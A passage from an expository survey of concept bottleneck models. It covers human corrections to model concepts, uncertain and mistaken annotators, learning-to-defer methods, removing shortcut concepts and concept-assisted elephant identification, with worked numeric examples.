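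*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) describes a model that is trained to respond to corrections and that updates other concepts when one is corrected. The model also has a side channel of unnamed variables, called residuals. A correction would normally leave these unchanged, but this model represents them in the same normal distribution as the concepts, so correcting "white throat" can also shift the residuals that vary with it. Training includes a loss based on the one that made Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model respond to corrections.

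They tested the design on birds, using 22 of the 112 concepts, and on a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, using 9 of its 85 concepts. The table gives task accuracy before any correction. The last row shows the accuracy a weighted sum can reach when it receives the true values of the remaining concepts.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, hard scores | 47.9% | 68.2% |
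| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Weighted sum of true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On birds, simulated corrections of all 22 concepts raised the new model's accuracy to above 90%. This is higher than the true concepts alone could support, so the residuals still contributed useful information after the corrections. On animals, the model was already 15.6 percentage points above the last row before any corrections, so much of its accuracy there must come from information that the user can't see in the nine concepts.

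With 500 residuals and without the additional loss, simulated corrections hardly changed the bird model's accuracy. With the loss, the model responded to corrections about as strongly as it did with 20 residuals. Both versions could pass corrections on to the residuals, so this ability alone was not enough to make corrections effective. Marcou and colleagues note that concepts and residuals may vary together across images but have little covariance within a single image, and the update uses only the within-image covariance.

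On the animal data, passing the first few simulated corrections on to other concepts made the concept predictions slightly worse on average, though they recovered as more corrections followed. A person who corrects only one or two concepts may therefore make some of the others less accurate.

### Making an ordinary network correctable

Many networks in use lack the concept layer that all these models have. A probe can predict a concept such as "striped chest" from a network's activations, but it doesn't show the user how to change them. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), offers a method for making such changes. The method trains a probe on a fairly small set of images with concept labels. When a person corrects a concept, it searches for new activations that bring the probe's prediction in line with the correction while staying as close as possible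 to the original ones. The remaining layers then compute a new answer from the edited activations.

As a simple example, suppose a network has only two activations, a and b, and a probe computes the logit for "striped chest" as 2a + b. For one photograph, a = −1 and b = 0, so the logit is −2 and the probability of stripes is 0.12. The person reports stripes, and the method sets a target logit of 3, or a probability of 0.95. The smallest change that reaches this target adds 2 to a and 1 to b, so both become 1.

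The edit's effect on the answer depends on the remaining layers. If they compute the log-odds of species A as a − 0.5b, the edit raises the result from −1 to 0.5 and changes the answer to A. If they compute a − 2b, the result is −1 both before and after the edit. The probe can read the stripes correctly in both networks, but this correction changes the answer only in the first.

Laguna and colleagues measure how correctable a network is by the average reduction in task loss that a correction brings:

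E[L_Y(before) − L_Y(after)]

They then fine-tune the network to increase this quantity. In simulated interventions, fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than the original ones, and on chest X-rays they responded better than CBMs. A person can then correct a network that was not designed to be corrected. But the concept scores alone don't determine its answer, as they do in a CBM with hard scores, because the edited activations still contain everything else the network has extracted from the image.

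## When the person is unsure or wrong

Simulated corrections are right by definition, but real people misjudge concepts. Replacing a model's score with a person's answer helps only if the person is more likely than the model to be right about that concept in that photograph.

A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still reduce the number of errors by replacing only the model's lowest-confidence readings. Suppose a model gives 100 concept readings, each for one concept in one photograph, and 10 are wrong. A person who judged the same 100 would get 15 wrong, so replacing every reading would raise the number of errors from 10 to 15. But suppose 6 of the model's 10 errors are among its 15 lowest-confidence readings. If the person replaces only those 15, at the same 15% error rate, they make about 2 errors. The model's other 4 errors remain, so the total falls to about 6.

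This assumes that the person finds the 15 uncertain readings no harder than the rest, but what is unclear to the model is often unclear to people too. Asking the person doesn't help if they get 6 of the 15 wrong, and it does harm if they get more wrong.

### Why the average error rate is not enough

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested fallible corrections on computer-generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, which differ in physical features such as foot shape. The program that draws each robot also records its features, so the true concept values are known for certain. An ordinary CBM with seven concepts classified 84.5% of the robots correctly without corrections. The table gives its accuracy after corrections from three simulated sources.

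| Source of corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert, right 80% of the time on every concept | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time overall | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when correcting a single concept. Further corrections undid part of the gain, probably because the expert was overwriting scores that were already mostly right.

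The language model was about as accurate as the expert, but its corrections did not help at all. Most of its errors were about whether the robot had knees. This concept needed correcting most often because the CBM's concept predictor could only guess at it, and so could the language model. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sources' answers about knees, the language model's corrections helped and the expert's did not. A person's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how useful their corrections will be, unless it is broken down by concept.

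Dropping a concept that the model can't detect can make corrections less useful. Forcing the weight on knees to zero made the CBM more accurate on its own, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points instead of about 8.

Accuracy can fall after a correction even when the person is right. When CLIP had labelled the robots' concepts for training, replacing all the scores with the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the scores with the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no yes-or-no answer had changed, so the loss came from erasing information that had leaked into the scores. Designers can run the same check before attributing a fall in accuracy to users' mistakes.

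### Recording how sure people are

Someone who can't see a bird's tail could say so instead of guessing, and a CBM can accept a probability such as 0.6 as a correction. However, meaningful probabilities are hard to get. The original CUB annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but nobody recorded what probability they meant by "probably" or which alternatives they had in mind.

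When an annotator is unsure, the designer has to choose what number a word like "probably" stands for and how widely to spread the doubt across the other options. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, found that both choices could change a model's accuracy considerably. Suppose an annotator says that a wing is probably brown, out of ten possible colours. If the designer reads "probably" as 0.7 and applies the same doubt to every colour, brown gets 0.7 and each of the other nine gets 0.3. The scores add up to 3.4, as if the wing had more than three colours, when the annotator may only have hesitated between brown and buff.

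They therefore built an interface, UElic, in which people enter probabilities directly. The person selects the options that seem plausible and drags a bar for each, for example 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one. They recruited 89 people online, each of whom judged all 28 groups of bird concepts on two photographs. Their models had misclassified about half the photographs. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 sets of probabilities.

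Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though many easy ratings of 0% for rare colours such as purple improved their results. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, the probabilities were too extreme: features rated unlikely were present more often than people said, and features rated nearly certain were present less often. Collins and colleagues suspect that people saved effort by leaving out possible options and rounding up to 100%. Many answers were also exactly 50%, where the interface's bar started.

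These comparisons treated the average annotations for each species as the truth, so a participant who accurately described an unusual bird could look badly calibrated. Collins and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found real mistakes when they checked the answers by hand.

### What uncertain corrections do to a model

Collins and colleagues first used images of ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, so they could control the amount of uncertainty. The task was to count the ones, and the concepts were the values of the digits. They blended each digit with an example of the opposite digit and made its label uncertain to match. At an uncertainty level of 0.6, for example, the label for a zero could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

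Models trained on labels of only zeros and ones benefited much less from corrections when the corrections were even slightly uncertain. Models trained at moderate uncertainty levels of 0.2 or 0.4 coped better with corrections at 0.4 or 0.6, so the training level did not have to match the user's exactly. Training on very uncertain labels was harmful.

An "unsure" label needs its own value. In the chest X-ray dataset, about 5% of the concept labels are marked as uncertain. Entering 0 for these labels made them indistinguishable from "absent", and corrections worked better with a value above 0. Koh and colleagues create the same problem by entering 0 for a hidden wing.

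For birds, Collins and colleagues mainly used concept embedding models, because ordinary CBMs handled uncertain corrections even less well. The most helpful training labels were averages of the confidence stated by all annotators of a species. Models trained on these averages also handled the noisier answers of individual annotators better, again as long as the labels were only moderately uncertain.

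The 89 participants' answers were still difficult for these models. Even when a procedure was given the right species and used it to choose the most helpful answer at each step, accuracy rose at first and then lost some of the gain, because the answers left until last were harmful. These often included judgements about the colour of the bird's upper parts. Training on uncertain labels reduced the losses but didn't prevent them. The participants gave their answers in advance, without seeing a model's scores, so the experiment tested human judgements but not how people work with a model.

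Mistakes in the training labels also affect later corrections. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate errors in concept labels reduce accuracy, interpretability and the benefit of corrections. Schmalwasser and colleagues' model, however, was hardly affected by 25% random errors, but it learned from synthetic pictures of single objects, where errors may do much less harm than in photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy concept annotations as a problem in six of the ten datasets most used for CBMs.

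### Learning when to ask

In an ordinary CBM, the user decides which scores to change, as Bogani and colleagues' participants did. A program that suggests concepts based only on the model's uncertainty doesn't account for how likely the person is to be right. A method called learning to defer also uses a record of the person's answers to learn in which cases the person is more likely to be right than the model. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to every concept and to the final label.

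Each predictor gets one additional output, "defer", written ⊥. A yes-or-no concept then has three possible outputs, and the label predictor for 200 bird species has 201. If the output is ⊥, the system uses the expert's answer. For each concept and for the label, the cost is

- 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right;
- λ + 1 if the model defers and the expert is wrong, and λ if the expert is right.

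The objective is to minimise the sum of these penalties. The designer sets λ, the penalty for asking a question, between 0 and 1. The model should therefore defer when the expert's probability of being right exceeds its own by more than λ. On the 15 uncertain readings in the earlier example, the expert is right 85% of the time and the model 60%, so the model should defer if λ is below 0.25. On the other 85, the model is right about 95% of the time and should never defer.

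A network can't learn from this cost directly, because a count of errors doesn't change smoothly as its weights change. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train each predictor with the loss

Ψ(truth) + (1 − λ) · 1[expert right] · Ψ(⊥) + λ · 1[expert wrong] · Σₖ Ψ(k)

where Ψ(k) is, in the simplest version, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to output k, the sum covers all outputs except ⊥, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ψ(truth) rewards the correct answer. If the expert was right on a training example, the loss also rewards deferring. If the expert was wrong, it rewards the model for giving any answer of its own.

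Suppose stripes are present in 60% of photographs like the current one, and the expert is right on 85% of them. With λ = 0.1, the loss gives an average weight of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.615 to "present", 0.415 to "absent" and 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 to ⊥. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are proportional to these weights, so ⊥ gets the highest probability and the network defers. With λ = 0.3, the weights are 0.645, 0.445 and 0.595, and the network answers "present". It switches from deferring to answering at λ = 0.25, as the rule requires.

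Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising the loss also minimises the original cost if the predictors share no parameters and the concept and label predictors are trained independently. For images, they train one large network, freeze it, and then train a small separate network for each concept on the frozen network's output.

### Tests with experts of different accuracy

Pugnana and colleagues used artificial data and simulated experts who were right on 100%, 80% or 60% of the concepts. The table gives results for jointly trained models. The proof doesn't cover these models, but they behaved much like the independently trained ones. "Kept" is the share of concept readings that the model made itself.

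| Expert's accuracy on concepts | Kept, λ = 0 | Concept accuracy, λ = 0 | Kept, λ = 0.1 | Concept accuracy, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 100.0% | 20.2% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 45.7% | 88.7% | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| 60% | 97.4% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 83.1% |
| No deferral of concepts | 100.0% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 83.9% |

The 80% expert was less accurate than the model without deferral, but together they were right on 88.7% of the concepts. The example of the 100 readings shows the same effect. The system deferred almost nothing to the 60% expert, even when deferring carried no penalty.

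Pugnana and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs labelled by people. Its 16 concepts can't separate some of the ten classes, such as deer and cats. With no penalty for asking the person (λ = 0), the full system reached 98.4% accuracy and gave 82% of the final labels itself. It reached only 90.7% when it could defer concepts but not labels, and 91.9% when it could defer labels but not concepts. An opaque network that could defer the label reached 94.7%. This comparison favours the full system, because the dataset has no human answers for the concepts and the researchers assumed a perfect expert for them. At λ = 0.5, the full system's accuracy fell to 82.9%, compared with 87.8% for the opaque network.

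For birds, the researchers drew the expert's concept answers at random, based on the uncertainty annotators had recorded, and assumed that the expert always knew the species. When λ was 0.05 or less, accuracy was close to 100% because the system passed nearly every species decision to this expert. At λ = 0.1, the system identified about 75% of the birds itself. Letting it defer concepts as well as species did not significantly change species accuracy.

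Concepts are meant to help people who can see stripes but can't name the sparrow, the opposite of an expert who knows every species but misjudges features. The method also applies the same penalty for consulting the expert on a concept as on a species, which Pugnana and colleagues call potentially impractical because a concept should be easier to judge.

The system worked as intended on one photograph of a sparrow, in which grass partly covered the bird's underparts and its back was hard to see. The system deferred five of the 112 concepts to the simulated expert, whose answers corrected the predicted species. In two other photographs, the simulated expert misjudged parts that weren't visible, and the system also deferred the species decision.

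### When the expert changes

To train such a system, the designer needs both the expert's answers and the correct answers for the training examples. With 112 concepts and a species to identify, that is 113,000 expert answers for every thousand photographs. The system learns from this record when to defer to the expert, and for a new question it must make that decision without the expert's answer.

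If a different person takes over, the system still defers according to the previous person's record. In the example of 100 readings, a replacement who is wrong on half of the 15 uncertain ones would make 7 or 8 errors there. Together with the 4 errors among the other 85, the total would be 11 or 12, worse than the model alone. A perfect replacement would only bring the total down to 4, because the system would never defer any of those 85. Pugnana and colleagues report no test in which the expert's accuracy changes after training.

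Another approach needs no record of the expert. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) lets a CBM withhold its answer when it is uncertain and has people confirm some of the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this kind of system on pictures of completed Sudoku boards, where the 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block was valid. They required 99% accuracy on the boards that the model decided. With blurry images, an ordinary CBM could decide 59% of the boards without help, 71% after simulated checks of up to three concepts on each remaining board, and 89% after checks of all 27. After subtracting the work of checking, they found a net saving in work of 67% at both levels of checking, so the additional checks gained nothing. The saving depends on people confirming the concepts correctly.

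*DeCoDe* (2025) criticises deferral methods that treat people as a safe fallback, and uses concepts to show the reasons for deferring. Later work, such as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), studies changes in the expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that keeps learning whom to ask while it is in use. One test grouped the human labels in CIFAR-10H into three simulated experts, each knowledgeable about four of the ten classes. The system learned to send images to the more suitable experts, and received substantially more accurate answers than a simpler method that picked an expert at random. The test covered only final labels, and to do the same for bird concepts, a system would have to learn how well each person judges each of the 112 features.

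## Making a correction last

When a person changes "striped chest" from 0.1 to 1, the correction applies only to that photograph. The concept predictor keeps its old weights and will probably miss the stripes on the next similar bird, so someone has to correct it again. Koh and colleagues left open how a model could learn from corrections to avoid repeating a mistake. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) distinguishes correcting a single prediction from a global edit, which changes how the model treats every input.

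The right edit depends on where the mistake arises. If the concept predictor misses stripes, the concept scores are wrong. But the label predictor can also misuse a correct score. Suppose a model has learned from photographs in which most waterbirds stand on a shore, and it counts "beach" as strong evidence for a waterbird. It may then label a woodpecker on a beach as a waterbird, even though its score for "beach" is accurate and needs no correction. A person could get the right label by changing that score to 0, but the new score would be false, and they would have to make the same change for every such photograph.

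### Remembering past corrections

A system can store corrections and reuse them when similar concept errors recur. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory to an ordinary CBM without changing its weights. For each past mistake m, the memory holds the concept values that a person entered and an encoding e_m, the input to the concept predictor's last layer for that image. For a new image with encoding e, the system finds the stored mistake with the smallest distance ‖e − e_m‖. If that distance is below a threshold t, the system enters the stored concept values. Otherwise it keeps the model's scores.

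For birds, the threshold t was 3.5, so a photograph at a distance of 2.8 from the nearest stored mistake would receive the correction for that mistake, and one at 4.1 would not. The designer looks for the largest threshold at which reusing corrections does not lower accuracy on images with known labels.

Steinmann and colleagues filled the memory with simulated corrections. In the bird test, these came from the model's mistakes on ordinary test photographs, and the new images were blurred, noisy or otherwise altered copies of those photographs. In two other tests, models classified handwritten digits as odd or even. One had been trained on very few nines, and the other made mistakes because of misleading colours. The table compares the memory with fine-tuning, or training the model further on the images that supplied the corrections.

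| Test | Ordinary CBM | With memory | Fine-tuned CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, few nines in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory raised accuracy from 5.0% to 88.7% on the bird photographs where it intervened. But it intervened on only about 290 of nearly 6,000 photographs, and missed 87% of the model's mistakes. In the two digit tests, it missed 64% and 73% of mistakes.

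The bird test was also easy, because every stored mistake had a near-duplicate among the new images. A stored correction of all 112 concepts works for another picture of the same species, but would cause errors on a picture of a similar-looking species.

The memory seldom applied a stored correction to cases that were already right: 0.8% of them for birds, and 1.1% and 3.2% in the digit tests. Not all of these corrections would have changed the answer. Steinmann and colleagues deliberately accepted many missed mistakes to keep these numbers low. If a real person made a wrong correction, the memory would store that too, and the system would repeat the error on similar images. Users can at least inspect the memory and delete a bad entry, whereas removing one bad correction from a fine-tuned network is hard.

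A memory helps only when mistakes resemble one another. On the standard digit data, the model was already 97.7% accurate and its few errors had little in common, so the memory never intervened.

### Removing a misleading concept

The error with the woodpecker on the beach comes from the weight on "beach", so a memory of corrected scores would not help. In a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer and a weighted sum to an existing network, a person can set that weight to zero. This edit, called pruning, applies to every image and requires no retraining.

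Yuksekgonul and colleagues had 30 people prune models after a change in the data. appliedAI illustrates such a change with keyboards that always appear with cats in the training images but not in the test images. A model trained on these images may treat a keyboard as evidence of a cat. Participants removed an average of 3.65 concepts per model in about 34 seconds.

The participants' choices worked better than removing concepts at random. They achieved about 80% of the improvement from greedy pruning, in which a program repeatedly removes the concept whose removal most improves accuracy on the new data, and about half the improvement from fine-tuning on that data. Greedy pruning itself therefore achieved only about five-eighths of the improvement from fine-tuning, so much of the participants' shortfall relative to fine-tuning comes from the limits of pruning rather than from poor choices.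 Greedy pruning and fine-tuning both need labelled images from the changed setting, while the participants needed none.

The result is less certain than these figures suggest. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, could generally reproduce the claims that post-hoc CBMs stay accurate and do not need labelled concept data, but not the claim about global editing. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, describe human pruning as only slightly less effective than fine-tuning, and mention that another study repeated the experiment. "Slightly" seems too weak, since pruning gave half the improvement of fine-tuning, and the failed reproduction is a reason to treat even that figure with caution.

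Pruning can also harm answers that were already right. Removing "beach" helps with the woodpecker, but it also removes evidence the model used to identify many gulls correctly. If the model has learned little about the birds themselves, it may have nothing to replace that evidence with. In the hybrid version of a post-hoc CBM, a second predictor receives the image embedding directly. Pruning a concept does not change this predictor, so the beach may still influence the answer.

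### Retraining so that the shortcut does not return

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, treat removing a concept as only the first step. They note that the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and that a model may perform poorly after losing a concept it relied on. Retraining on the original images can help restore performance, but it creates the same incentive as before to learn a shortcut.

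In their experiments with bird photographs, a post-hoc CBM had to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land, so the model could use the background as a shortcut. It had a long list of possible concepts but gave weight to only a few, including "beach", "harbor" and "lake". People marked such background concepts for removal, but after ordinary retraining, "water" was among the most important concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" among those for landbirds. Participants saw only the concepts the model was using at the time, so they could not mark ones it would adopt later.

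Enouen and Galhotra's retraining method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data so that backgrounds no longer predict the answer. It first records the scores v of all the removed concepts for every training image. It then makes a second copy of these records with the class labels y shuffled at random, which breaks any link between background and bird. A classifier learns to tell shuffled records from real ones. If η(y, v) is its estimated probability that a record is shuffled, the corresponding image gets the weight

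u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v))

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds, 45 on land and 5 on water. After shuffling, each of the four combinations occurs about 25 times. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5, or 5. With these weights, each group counts as 25 images. Knowing the background no longer helps to predict the class, so training does not push the model to substitute "water" for "lake", even though nobody marked "water".

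With so few unusual images, training can become unstable, because five photographs count as much as 45. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the common images by adding pictures of the removed concepts. It might blend bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water, using 75% of the original picture and 25% of the bamboo, and keep the label "waterbird". The probability of altering an image is

p = ((u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

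where γ was 2 in most experiments. In the example, the method alters every waterbird on water and no waterbird on land. An image with a weight of 2.8, about halfway between the two, would have a probability of 0.25.

Six computer science graduate students each gave feedback by marking misleading concepts in two kinds of model, a post-hoc CBM and PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches instead of phrases. They did this for the bird task and for a cat-versus-dog task in which indoor or outdoor scenes were the shortcut. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

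| Treatment | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3 / 71.9 | 80.9 / 52.4 | 63.5 / 25.8 | 92.9 / 84.5 |
| Removal only | 92.6 / 74.4 | 81.4 / 55.0 | 61.2 / 13.9 | 89.0 / 73.9 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 92.4 / 72.5 | 81.2 / 53.3 | 66.9 / 33.2 | 93.1 / 84.4 |
| Removal, reweighting only | 93.2 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 56.1 | 80.0 / 55.6 | 93.1 / 87.3 |
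| CBDebug | 93.7 / 79.4 | 82.3 / 57.3 | 73.6 / 51.9 | 93.4 / 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little but made the post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the post-hoc CBM had fewer concepts to fall back on, since it used only 10 to 30 while PIP-Net used 100 to 200. CBDebug raised both figures in all four cases, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. For the post-hoc CBM on birds, worst-group accuracy varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting alone did better than the full method.

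The students' average agreement about PIP-Net's patches was 98% for birds and 82% for cats and dogs. For the post-hoc CBM's phrases, it was only 51% and 45%. A background is apparently easier to recognise in a picture than to judge from a word such as "bamboo". The students did not need to know much about birds, and the instructions told them that some of the listed concepts were misleading, which a specialist using a real model would not be told.

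Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo, which marked more concepts than the students had. With its feedback, CBDebug achieved a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on cats and dogs, similar to the results with people. They used the same automated feedback on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and the person's sex was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Removing concepts without retraining left an average accuracy of only 19.9%.

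After CBDebug, the leading concepts for waterbirds were all features of birds, but they included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape", which hardly seem typical of waterbirds. Someone would still have to check the new list. The method also removes a concept for every class, so it does not suit a concept that is good evidence for one class and a shortcut for another.

*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way to delete a concept without most of the computation that retraining requires. The method estimates what the model's parameters would have been if the concept had been left out of training, by calculating how they shift as the concept's weight in the loss is reduced. But because this approximates ordinary retraining on the same images, the model could presumably still learn another shortcut.

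### Editing an ordinary network through its concepts

Laguna and colleagues' method lets a person correct an ordinary network, but only for one image at a time. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents CBM-HNMU, which changes the network itself. CBM-HNMU builds a temporary CBM that imitates the network, edits the CBM, and trains the network to follow the edited version.

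The method begins with classes that the network often confuses, such as bougainvilleas and sword lilies. It extracts visual features from the network, uses CLIP to score them against phrases written by ChatGPT, and fits a weighted sum of these scores to the network's outputs for the confused classes. A program then uses labelled images to find harmful concepts, which are those that lowered the score of the right class or raised the score of a wrong one, added up over all the images. It sets their weights to zero. For the two flowers, one harmful concept was "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", because their centres look alike.

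The edited CBM's correction is passed back to the original network by changing how the network's probability is divided among the confused classes. Suppose the network gave 0.5 to bougainvillea, 0.4 to sword lily and 0.1 to all other flowers combined. If the edited CBM assigns 30% of the first two classes' combined 0.9 to bougainvillea and 70% to sword lily, the new targets are 0.27 for bougainvillea, 0.63 for sword lily and still 0.1 for the rest. The network then trains briefly on these targets. Keeping the other probabilities fixed is meant to protect its answers on other classes.

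Accuracy rose for all six types of network tested, by about one percentage point on average and 2.64 at most. In the six comparisons that Xiong and colleagues report, removing the same number of concepts at random produced about 40% of the improvement, so part of it does not depend on finding the harmful concepts. The extra training on validation images may account for some of that. The improvement shrank considerably when they edited all the classes at once. They report net accuracy, which doesn't show how many right answers became wrong.

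A program chose the edits, not a person. Thirty paid volunteers rated the removed concepts afterwards and agreed, on average, that they were relevant to both of the confused classes. Their ratings support the program's choices, but don't show whether people could have found these concepts themselves or would have made better edits.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Instead of repairing a model, a user could switch to one that never relied on the unwanted concept. Several CBMs can be about equally accurate while using different evidence, for example wing pattern in one and beak shape in another. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train ten such models together. The models share one large frozen network, and each adds a small set of its own parameters. Training minimises

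max L_Y + λ max L_C − α (1 − S)

where the two maxima are the worst task loss and worst concept loss among the ten models, and S is the average similarity between their concept scores for the same image. The first two terms keep every model accurate, and the last rewards differences between them. A model qualifies if its combined error is close to that of a good reference model, with a tolerance of about 1.5 percentage points each in task and concept accuracy.

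On birds, the top ten concepts from each of the ten models included 63 different concepts in total, compared with 51 for models trained separately. On a dataset of animals, training used 2.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 37. One of the animal models relied on "jungle" to recognise deer, and a user who considers that a shortcut could pick another model that gives "jungle" less weight.

A computed measure can also guide the choice of model. Feng and colleagues trained ten models to detect wavy hair. Among people who had it, they compared how often each model detected it in those who were young and those who were not. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points, although the models were about equally accurate. The smallest gap among ten may be partly luck, and a developer could also pick whichever model makes a product look best. Feng and colleagues recommend setting the criteria in advance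 and reporting all the models.

Two models with the same accuracy can be right about different images. If both are 90% accurate, switching from one to the other could turn up to 10% of all answers from right to wrong while correcting as many others. If all ten models scored every concept perfectly as 0 or 1, their concept scores would be identical and S would be 1. For bobcats and leopards, the average similarity was only 0.16, although the models were highly accurate on both animals. The size of a score must therefore depend on much more than whether the feature is present, and this could include leakage. A user who picks a model because it gives little weight to "jungle" would still need to check that its other scores don't contain the same information.

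## Correcting an image search through concepts

A ranger who photographs an elephant may want to know which elephant it is. An image search compares the new photograph (the query) with stored photographs of known animals (the gallery) and lists the most similar ones for the ranger to look through. This is more practical than a classifier, which would have to be trained on every elephant in the area and retrained whenever a new one turned up. Adding an elephant to the gallery takes only one more picture. But if the right elephant is not near the top of the list, the ranger can only keep scrolling, because an ordinary search offers nothing to correct.

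### How a search ranks images

An encoder network turns each image into an embedding z, usually the values of an internal layer of a trained image classifier. The program ranks the gallery images by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. CLIP-based models use the same measure to match phrases with images.

Two measures describe how good the list is. Recall@k is the share of queries with at least one correct result in the top k. RecallAccuracy@k is the share of all top-k results, across queries, that are correct. If the top five results include two correct images for one of two queries and none for the other, Recall@5 is 50% and RecallAccuracy@5 is 20%.

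Recall@k depends heavily on how many correct images the gallery holds. Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, give the chance that a random list of k images succeeds when P of the G gallery images are correct:

R_rand@k = 1 − C(G − P, k) / C(G, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Half of the CUB bird dataset contains about 5,900 photographs of 100 species, so a query has about 58 correct answers. A random list of ten would include one of them about 9% of the time. For an elephant with only one earlier photograph in a gallery of the same size, the chance would be 0.17%.

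An ordinary CBM can serve as the encoder, but correcting its concepts doesn't affect the search. The network computes z, uses z to compute the concept scores, and then predicts the label from those scores. If a person changes "striped chest" from 0.1 to 1, the predicted species may change, but z does not, so the results stay the same. Searching with the concept scores instead of z would let corrections change the ranking, but the search would lose everything the concepts leave out, such as the exact outline of an elephant's ear.

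### Adding a person's codes to a network's ranking

*ElephantBook* (Kulits, Wall and colleagues, 2021) describes a system used in Kenya that keeps both kinds of evidence and combines them at the end. The team built it with the Mara Elephant Project, which monitors an area with about 2,500 elephants. People describe each elephant with a code called SEEK, which records sex, age and tusks, then the type and position of tears and holes in each ear, then any extreme feature such as a missing tail. A wildcard stands for anything the coder can't determine. Separately, a program called CurvRank traces the edge of the ear and compares it with stored outlines.

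The system ranks known elephants by

score = d − 0.1 × r

where d is the average difference between the two codes and r is CurvRank's matching score. Each attribute contributes 0 to the average if the codes agree, 1 if they differ and 0.6 if either has a wildcard. Age gets a weight of only 0.4 because people find it hard to judge. The elephant with the lowest score comes first.

Suppose the codes have ten attributes, none of them age. Elephant A differs from the new sighting in one attribute (d = 0.10) and its ear outline matches well (r = 1.0), so its score is 0. Elephant B agrees on everything except one wildcard (d = 0.06), but its outline matches poorly (r = 0.2), so its score is 0.04. The codes alone would have put B first, but including the outline puts A first.

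Kulits and colleagues tested the system with codes written by seven undergraduates they had trained, rather than by elephant experts. Searching by code generally found the right elephant more often than searching by outline, and combining the two worked better than either alone. With two earlier sightings of each elephant in the database, the right one was among the top five results for 66.7% of sightings and among the top 15 for 92.9%. However, only 33 elephants had the three codes this test requires. If the search covered only those 33, a random list of 15 would include the right one 45% of the time. Kulits and colleagues expect matching to get harder as the database grows, although more sightings of each elephant should help.

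The Mara Elephant Project began using the system in January 2021. Its staff found accurate coding the hardest part, especially estimating an elephant's age and, to a lesser degree, its sex.

Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly (2024), in *Are They the Same Picture?*, use ElephantBook, which Beery had also worked on, as their example of a system that concepts might improve. They object that the weight given to the person's ranking has to be tuned to each user's expertise. The person also has to fill in the code without the network's help. In a CBM, the network could propose the attributes and the person would correct only some of them.

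### Searching by comparison

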